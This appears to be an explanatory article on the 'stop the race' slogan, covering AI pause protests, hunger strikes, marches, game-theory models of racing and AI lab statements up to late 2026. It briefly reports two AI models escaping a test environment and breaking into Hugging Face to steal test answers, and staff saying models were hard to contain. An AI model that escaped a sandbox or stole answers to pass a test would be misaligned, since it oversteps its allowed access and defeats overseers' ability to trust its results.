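# "Stop the race": the protest slogan against competition to build AGI

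## What does "stop the race" ask for, and who says it?

"Stop the race" is a slogan of protesters who want companies to halt work on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Common variants are "stop the AI race" and "stop the AGI race". Protesters have chanted it and put it on placards since May 2023, and in 2026 a protest group in San Francisco took the name Stop the AI Race. The race is the competition between AI companies, and between countries, to build more powerful systems first. Protesters blame it for much of the danger they see in AI, because a company that expects a rival to overtake it has little reason to slow down and check what it is building.

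The best-known competitors are the American companies OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They train frontier models, which are AI models that match or exceed the most capable yet built. Their longer-term goals are artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Usage varies, and OpenAI defines AGI in terms of jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition the protest group Stop AI (2025) quotes in a press release.

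People inside the companies describe their situation much as the protesters do. By July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), industry leaders were coming to agree that development might soon have to slow down, and that no single laboratory could slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. That November, Meta's chief warned that "superintelligence is arriving", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) linked the remark to new demands for a halt.

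The fear of human extinction starts from the fact that developers train a model on data rather than write its behaviour line by line, so they cannot read its code to find out what it will do or what aims it has acquired. A model that surpassed the best human researchers at AI research could design a more capable successor, which could do the same again. Stop AI calls this recursive self-improvement and regards it as the step from AGI to superintelligence. If the resulting system had aims that conflicted with human survival, people would be in roughly the same position as the many species that humans have driven extinct. ControlAI, a campaign group, adds that no method exists to contain or control such a system.

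One can dispute every link in that chain, but prominent researchers take the conclusion seriously. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* lists among the signatories Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom it describes as the three most-cited AI researchers in the world, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The statement doesn't quantify the risk, and the figures that protesters quote vary widely. Stop AI's announcement *Next Protest At OpenAI* gives 19% from a survey of AI researchers (the organisers' own reading of it), 50% from Hinton and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Nobody has a method for calculating such a figure. There are also well-known dissenters,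 including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. PauseAI, another protest group, acknowledges his disagreement in one of its flyers.

### The open letter of March 2023

The protesters' vocabulary goes back to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology. It described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control.

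The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. Other AI research could continue, because the signatories wanted to halt only what the letter called the "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models".

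More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Musk, who announced xAI that July. No pause followed. A year later Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, wrote of the companies in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that "if anything they have sped up". He did see governments act, through an American executive order on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries at the first AI Safety Summit, and the European Union's AI Act. But he still judged the creation of the most powerful systems "largely ungoverned".

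Some critics thought the letter asked for too much or asked the wrong people. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought it asked for too little. He wanted a pause with no end date, because he thought making such systems safe might take decades and six months seemed pointless. The Future of Life Institute has since moved some way towards his position. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for their doing so. The institute counts about 134,000 signatures on the statement, roughly four times as many as on the 2023 letter.

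### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the letter. The group wants a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It proposes a treaty to establish the halt and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs.

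PauseAI (2024) set the limit at GPT-4. A system exceeds it if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its developers expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. The next version, PauseAI (2025), replaced the reference to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, so the threshold changed little. The newer text also includes the word "temporary" in its headline demand, but PauseAI allows that the problem of controlling such systems may have no solution, in which case it would never permit their training.

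PauseAI holds that individual countries, above all the United States, can and should pause at once, but it does not expect any country or company to sacrifice its competitive position for long while others carry on. Writing for the group in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes say that a unilateral pause, in which one party halts whatever the others do, "is no long-term answer". They treat the race as a coordination problem in which many participants would prefer to stop but will not stop alone. They also call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", chosen partly because a movement needs one simple demand. PauseAI has spent under $600,000 in three years and has organisers in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leaders.

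Stop AI, which activists in the San Francisco Bay Area founded in 2024, wants governments to ban AGI permanently. It argues that no experiment could show that a system more intelligent than people will stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build one. PauseAI disagrees, leaving open the possibility that researchers will one day have enough evidence of safety. Stop AI's argument is weak in requiring a permanent guarantee, which no experiment can give for any technology. The group has to rely on the size of the possible loss to justify requiring one for AGI.

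Stop AI wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level, disband the companies devoted to making them, and track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. It would also outlaw all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would first limit training to 10²⁵ operations, the same limit PauseAI uses, and then lower the limit to 10¹², which it says would still allow specialised tools. It compares the lower figure with the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but this confuses a total number of operations with a speed. Watson ran at about 80 trillion operations a second, so it would have reached the limit in about an eightieth of a second. A cap that low would rule out nearly every neural network now in use, including those in specialised tools.

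The two groups also differ in method. PauseAI's leaders say its protests show how many ordinary voters care. Stop AI favours non-violent civil disobedience, an approach that UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traces to British climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion. Police have arrested some Stop AI members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The event page for the group's protest at OpenAI lists 40 people as attending. Stop AI hopes to bring 3.5% of the American population, or about 12 million people, into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on movements that overthrew governments.

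### ControlAI and Stop the AI Race

ControlAI mostly lobbies rather than holding street protests. It formed in October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Its first target was AI companies' "responsible scaling policies", their own rules for adding safeguards as models grow. In its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group dismissed these policies as permission to build ever larger models without real limits. It now aims to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence. By its own count, it has briefed more than 300 legislators in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, built a coalition of over 110 supporters in the British Parliament, and helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials in the United States. These figures measure contact and endorsement, not legislation.

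A ban on superintelligence alone is narrower than what PauseAI or Stop AI wants, because companies could keep competing to build better models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. ControlAI's main page defines superintelligence as an AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". It is hard to tell from this definition where companies would have to stop, because a regulator could not measure that kind of power before training began.

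Stop the AI Race, which Michaël Trazzi organises, addresses company heads directly. It demands that the chief executive of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", according to *Stop AI march*, Robin Sloan's account from July 2026. The pause is conditional, so it obliges nobody to stop today. Sloan joined the march because the demand was definite and the executives could meet it. Stop the AI Race points out that one of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would be open to the idea.

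The group has not always kept to that demand. Trazzi, in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, also announced a march to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. That request is not conditional on rivals elsewhere pausing too. If the city granted it, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop work there while competitors elsewhere continued, which is close to the unilateral pause that the group's main demand avoids.

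### Who uses the words

The exact phrase belongs most clearly to Trazzi's group, whose website is stoptherace.ai. A placard at its March 2026 march read "Stop the race it's paws-ible", according to exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026). Other organisations' publications often express the idea but rarely use the slogan. PauseAI's two proposals do not contain the word "race", though one of its flyers includes the phrase "a worldwide pause on the race to superintelligence", and Meindertsma said in May 2024 that the governments meeting at a summit in Seoul were the only ones with the power "to stop this race". Stop AI argues that the companies leading the AI race are in the United States, "so we have to stop it here first".

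ControlAI also describes AI development as a race, but it doesn't use the slogan. It writes that companies "are racing" to build superintelligence, and its *Campaign Statement* refers to "multiple competing efforts". Max Winga, one of its advocates, comes closest to the slogan in CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’*, where he says that someone needs to "stop the mad race to build superintelligence".

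"Pause", "ban" and "freeze" name actions that a company can take or a government can order. Stopping a race is different because it involves several competitors, and one of them can drop out without ending it. The word "race" also leaves open how long a halt should last, and even whether there must be one, since a race ends when somebody wins.

Activists still mix the terms freely. Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban, took part in a "Stop the AI Race" protest, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the call for a walkout on 20 October 2026, lists Stop the AI Race among its 18 partners, along with a nurses' union and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Those who joined the walkout wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

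## Where has the slogan appeared since 2023?

### London, 2023 to 2025

An early version of the slogan appeared on 24 May 2023 outside University College London, where Sam Altman was speaking on a world tour. Protesters held signs calling on him to "stop the AGI suicide race", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023). One accused him through a megaphone of having a Messiah complex. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (Kahn, 2023) reports that between chants the protesters talked to curious audience members queuing for the 985-seat auditorium.

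Alistair Stewart, a UCL graduate student who helped organise the protest, told Kahn that his group wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment". By that he meant finding a way to keep a future superintelligent system from harming civilisation. His group shared many aims with PauseAI, whose members had started picketing Google DeepMind's London offices that week, but was not affiliated with it. PauseAI therefore probably didn't coin the slogan.

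After the talk Altman went over to the protesters and argued with Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student who worked on solar geoengineering and existential risk. Futerman told him to "stop trying to build an AGI" and to work on making AI systems safe. He said that if they both thought AGI could be dangerous, he didn't see why anyone should take the risk. Altman answered that "a race towards AGI is a bad thing", and that failing to make progress on safety was bad too. But he thought safety could come only through "capability progress", meaning that researchers have to build stronger systems to understand how they work, even if that is risky.

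The two men agreed that the race was bad, but neither persuaded the other about whether safety research can progress without more powerful models. If Altman was right, a halt would also delay the research meant to make a restart safe. Futerman's position holds only if researchers can still learn a good deal from existing models. Business Insider, retelling a report in The Guardian, placed the event at Oxford, probably because Futerman studied there. Kahn places it at UCL, as does *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* (Vincent, 2023).

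A year later, on 13 May 2024, PauseAI members chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" outside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in London, a week before the AI summit in Seoul. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) counted protests in 13 countries that day, including Brazil, Germany and Australia. The protesters wanted governments to freeze new frontier models until companies agreed to thorough safety testing. In his speech, Futerman this time talked about how AI companies treat their workers and take other people's work to train their models, which he considered proof that nobody could trust the companies. Another protester, Anthony Bailey, held a sign that read "The human race is Russian roulette", a pun on "race".

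On 30 June 2025, PauseAI protesters chanted "Stop the race, it's unsafe" outside Google DeepMind's London office. Their specific complaint concerned Google's pledge at the Seoul summit to test its models rigorously and to be open about the process, including any part that governments played in it. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a safety report. About a month later it published what PauseAI calls a "barebones" summary that did not mention outside evaluation, and it later added a vague reference to external testers.

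PauseAI asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set dates for its future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and independent bodies that test each model. Google could have met all three requests without leaving the race. PauseAI still wanted a moratorium in the long run, but it argued that a company that breaks small promises while the risks are low will not keep larger ones later.

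### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wrote "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" on a chalkboard beside him, as Morgan (2026) recounted in UnHerd. Reichstadter had helped found Stop AI but left it in August after internal disputes. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, and he gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking for a meeting with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

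Reichstadter explained his demands in The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end*. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own fast outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. A photograph in *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes outside the offices* (2025) shows him next to a sign reading "Hunger strike Day 2 Deepmind stop the AI race". He asked DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did the same. The San Francisco Standard attributes the same condition to Reichstadter, but none of his three listed demands includes it, and he had called on Anthropic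 to stop immediately. Six months later, Trazzi's conditional demand became the demand of Stop the AI Race.

Trazzi fainted and stopped fasting after about a week, on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet, who was fasting with him, continued. Reichstadter lasted 30 days. Morgan found that the strikes attracted a fair amount of press coverage but no response from either company. Reichstadter had said he would continue until Amodei agreed to see him, so he failed by his own standard. Trazzi could claim slightly more success, since DeepMind's Hassabis spoke favourably of a conditional pause the following January. But that was weaker than the commitment Trazzi had asked for, and Hassabis may have had reasons unrelated to the strike.

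### The marches of 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched through London's King's Cross area with Pull the Plug, a new British group that campaigns against the harm AI products already do. They passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and PauseAI (2026) called on the heads of the other leading companies to back a pause in principle, as Hassabis had. One placard read "if you can't steer, don't race". This is milder than "stop the race" because it would allow a company to continue if it can show that it controls what it builds.

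Trazzi's group held its first march on 21 March, from Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), he said he thought a conditional pause would be enforceable once every company had agreed to one. The speakers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and David Krueger of Evitable, a campaign group.

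The organisers planned a second march for 27 June, then moved it to 11 July. In its invitation, Stop The AI Race promised "the biggest march to end the AI race, ever", but by July thirteen groups were taking part and Trazzi was calling the event simply "The AI Protest". He had also added China, in brackets, to the list of those who would have to stop. Sloan, who walked with the marchers from OpenAI to Anthropic, described a "goofy and polite" crowd with a marching band. A blue banner at the front said that powerful, unpredictable AI is not inevitable.

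The third march, which asked San Francisco to declare an AI emergency, took place on Thursday 17 September. Trazzi's announcement gives only the weekday, but *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) placed the march on the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference in the city, and *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported on it that day. The march was a hurried response to statements by Amodei, who had called for slower development on 12 September, and Altman, who had warned two days later that people could lose control of the future to AI. Trazzi noted that both had asked for government intervention and that the federal government had not responded, so his group appealed to the city instead.

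### "Freeze AI now"

By autumn 2026, the largest coalition was using "freeze" instead of "stop". Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions launched in August, called the national walkout of 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now!" Rallies took place across 50 American cities and college campuses. Students in the Boston area planned to demand a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, KQED saw signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, spoke at that rally, so the older slogan appeared at least in his group's name.

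The idea of a race also persisted. Irreplaceable's walkout page quotes Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". It also quotes Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who wrote of "a blind race to build a death machine first". Both men used the word to describe what the companies were doing, while the organisers called their demand a "freeze". More marches followed on 14 November, and PauseAI held a rally on 21 November. That month, Common Dreams still wrote of calls to "halt" the AI race.

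A broad coalition could probably agree on "freeze" more easily. A person can want to freeze AI because of electricity prices or schoolwork without having any view on competition between laboratories. But "freeze" makes it less clear who would have to do what. Sloan wrote that he would have stayed away from the July march if its organisers had built it around the idea that AI is bad.

### Who turns up, and why

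Protesters had worries besides extinction from the start. At UCL in 2023, Stewart mentioned jobs, bias, misinformation and polarisation before existential threats. Tara Steele, a freelance writer at the 2024 protest, had seen demand for her work fall sharply since ChatGPT came out, though she said her main reason for coming was the danger from future models. In 2026, organisations that work on these other issues began to take part.

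Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* found that data centres and their water use were among the most common complaints at the February march. Global Action Plan, an environmental group coordinating protests against data centres around Britain that weekend, supported the march. A picture-book illustrator had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. The day ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd that they disagreed about much but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

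A similar mixture was forming in the United States. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a run of protests early in 2026, including a march by 200 people on Virginia's state capital against data centres. The San Francisco march on 21 March drew academics, former employees of AI laboratories and members of QuitGPT, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). Before the July march, Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's description of the participants as "half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups". Alexander, who was jokingly calling the AI safety movement a conspiracy, thought a protest of this kind basically had to combine the two groups.

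Stop AI, which had once carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", broadened its message for another reason. Matthew Hall, who became its leader in autumn 2025, moved the group away from talking only about extinction because he thought that people who are too frightened "just kind of shut down". By Morgan's account, a founding member who apparently objected to the change stormed out of a planning meeting that November. He later came back to ask for access to the group's money, and hit Hall when he was refused. The group expelled him, and he later disappeared. One of the group's advisers then urged activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Wynd Kaufmyn, another of its leaders, says the group now also talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses.

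The people in a wider coalition don't all want the same thing. A pause in frontier development would do little for the illustrators, because existing models can already imitate their work. It wouldn't necessarily stop the data centres either, since companies would still need computers to run the models they have. Some people who marched in London because of extinction risk complained that general speeches against big technology companies had crowded out the subject. *You should come to the AI protest*, a post written before the July march for safety-minded readers who were reluctant to attend, argues that if they all stay at home to protect their reputations, nobody will say in public what they believe in private.

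*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, written by a marcher, also describes the main task as getting people to speak openly. It says the March protest was meant to make company heads say "the obvious thing they should be shouting from the rooftops".

Some critics think the alarm is artificial. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in December 2023 that people were "exploiting the fear about the technology" and might scare the public away from something beneficial. Others suspect AI companies of promoting the alarm, since they might gain from making their products sound immensely powerful. If the danger is only a sales pitch, people are safer than the protesters believe, and Futerman said at UCL that he hoped this was true of Altman: "maybe he's selling a grift. I sure as hell hope he is".

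Organisers usually reply by naming others who are worried. Trazzi told Campbell that "it's the lab CEOs themselves" who say the risk is real, and Steele cited the company heads and prizewinning researchers. The company heads are poor witnesses because the critics suspect them of exaggerating the risk. Geoffrey Hinton is a better witness because he left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology.

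### How many came

Even the largest of these protests were small. The table gives the wording and turnout of each gathering, with the source of each count.

| Date and place | Wording | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2023, UCL | "Stop the AGI suicide race" | Half a dozen, according to Kahn; "a handful", according to Vincent |
| 13 May 2024, London | "Stop the race, it's not safe" | About 20, according to TIME |
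| 30 June 2025, London | "Stop the race, it's unsafe" | A few dozen, according to Transformer |
| 28 February 2026, London | "If you can't steer, don't race" | About 300 at the peak, according to Transformer; more than 300, according to PauseAI; 500 over the day, according to Pull the Plug |
| 21 March 2026, San Francisco | "Stop the AI Race" | "Dozens" outside Anthropic, according to Campbell; nearly 200, according to Tech Newsday |
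| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | "Stop the AI Race" | "Low hundreds", according to Sloan; other estimates reach about 400 |
| 17 September 2026, San Francisco | "Stop the AI Race" | About two dozen, according to Torrez |
| 20 October 2026, San Francisco | "Freeze AI Now" | About two dozen, according to KQED |

Most of the differing counts are compatible. Pull the Plug's 500 includes people who came only to the assembly after the February march. Campbell's "dozens" describes the crowd at the first stop on 21 March, and others may have joined later. The organisers' figure for that march was about 200, close to Tech Newsday's.

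In February Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, said every protest the group held was bigger than the last. That was true of London, where attendance rose roughly tenfold in eight months. In San Francisco attendance fell from the low hundreds in July to about two dozen in September, the same week the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for government action. This must be partly because Trazzi organised the September march within days and held it on a Thursday morning, whereas the earlier ones were on Saturdays.

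The October walkout was also on a weekday, and it relied on many small gatherings instead of one large one. If 50 rallies had each drawn as many people as the one at OpenAI, about 1,200 would have taken part nationwide, several times as many as at any single march under the older slogan.

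## Is competition between AI companies the core danger?

Campaigners argue that competition can make AI companies take more risk than any of them wants, even if none of them is reckless. A company's leaders might think their next model may be dangerous and want six months to study it, but a rival may release a comparable model in two months and take their customers, investors and best researchers. So they cut the tests short. The rival's leaders, who have the same worries, see the new model come out and cut their own tests short too.

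Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian that many of the AI company leaders he spoke to in 2023 had privately wanted a pause, "but they were trapped in this race to the bottom". This is a campaigner's second-hand account, but company leaders have since said much the same in public.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain the harm racing does. Each developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the highest level it has built so far. The developer is safe as long as its range stays ahead of its frontier. Safety research extends the range, and a developer can also stop advancing the frontier while the range catches up. In a race, a developer that stops loses ground to its rivals. Racing also gives safety researchers less time with each generation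 of models before the next one arrives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about rivalry between countries, adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to debate the risks.

### The conditional pause

Stop the AI Race wants every major laboratory to promise to pause if the others do, so that none has to fear being overtaken. The group first marched after Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause from its responsible scaling policy, according to *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026).

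In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Sloan thought this passage reflected the spirit of the protesters' demand. Trazzi objects that expecting to pause isn't committing to it. An expectation can turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise, so a rival cannot safely rely on it. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* makes a similar complaint. It notes that when CNN asked Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow or pause, he answered, "We're going to keep building it."

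An invented example shows why a commitment could matter. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios compared the AI race to one in July 2026.

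Now suppose A pledges to pause if B does. If B makes the same pledge, both pause and A gets 3 instead of the 1 it would have got by refusing. If B refuses, A's pledge never takes effect and A gets 1, the same as if it had refused. The pledge therefore can't leave A worse off than refusing, provided that A would find out if B cheated. The companies would also need to agree on a starting date, because if each waits for the other to stop first, neither will.

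Suppose a company that cheats in secret escapes notice with probability p, and that detection sends both companies back to racing. Cheating then yields 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3p. This is more than the 3 from honest pausing when p is greater than 2/3. On these numbers, even fairly poor inspection would be enough to deter cheating. But if racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would be the better choice once p passed 2/9. The more a company expects to gain by reaching superintelligence first, the better the inspectors have to be.

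Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for whoever does it. In the example, the danger from a company's own system might reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. Each company would then prefer to pause if the other did, and cheating would yield at most 2, even if nobody noticed. The companies would still race if they distrusted each other, but they would need much less policing.

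Inspection also has drawbacks, which the table leaves out. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a working pause would involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide. On this view, rivals generally know what institution they need, and the hard part is getting them to commit to it. In the example, a company would rather keep racing if admitting inspectors lowered its payoff by more than 2.

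### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies how much caution competitors give up when they cannot make an agreement. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

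A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains seε/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or full precautions if that is 1 or more.

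More rivals and more enmity both lower s. A higher μ raises s, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. The next table gives the risk of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
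| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so these results are not forecasts. They do support the direction of the campaigners' argument, that rivalry by itself can push sensible teams into taking very large risks. Extra teams nearly always make matters worse, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams or merging them.

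In their model, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, which is a problem for anyone who wants companies to inspect one another. When every capability is public, the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes few when a rival is close. But teams in this model cannot agree to stop or respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can adjust their speed over time, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. In that model, the firms do not race forever if the risk of disaster is high enough, but they keep racing if it is low. Openness may well be harmful in a race without rules but still necessary for a pause.

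*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes into account the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release, but it assumes that a model creates risk only after deployment. Events have already contradicted this assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

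### What people inside the companies say

Demis Hassabis has come closest to giving the protesters what they want. When asked in January 2026 whether he favoured a joint pause, he said "I think so", but he set no terms that a rival could hold Google DeepMind to.

On 28 July, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By "automated" they meant AI research done by AI systems, which they feared could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

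*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signatories Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names from the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The signatories made up only about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

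The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. Some wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which is very close to the protesters' slogan. Nate Soares, who spoke at Trazzi's marches, thought the statement was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. In the two-company example, the signatories were asking for better inspection, which lowers p, but not for the pledge itself.

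The language grew stronger in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. He believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported his remarks alongside those of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two days later because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

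Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). His plan includes common safety standards, limits on the rate of progress, and, as the most difficult step, an international "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. He reasoned that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Such a limit falls short of what the marchers want because the race would continue at a lower speed.

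*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests and that researchers had no technical solution. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how typical they are, but neither company denied the problem in its reply. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

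Staff have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use. That would ease the pressure to release early, but the companies could still compete by using the models to build better ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

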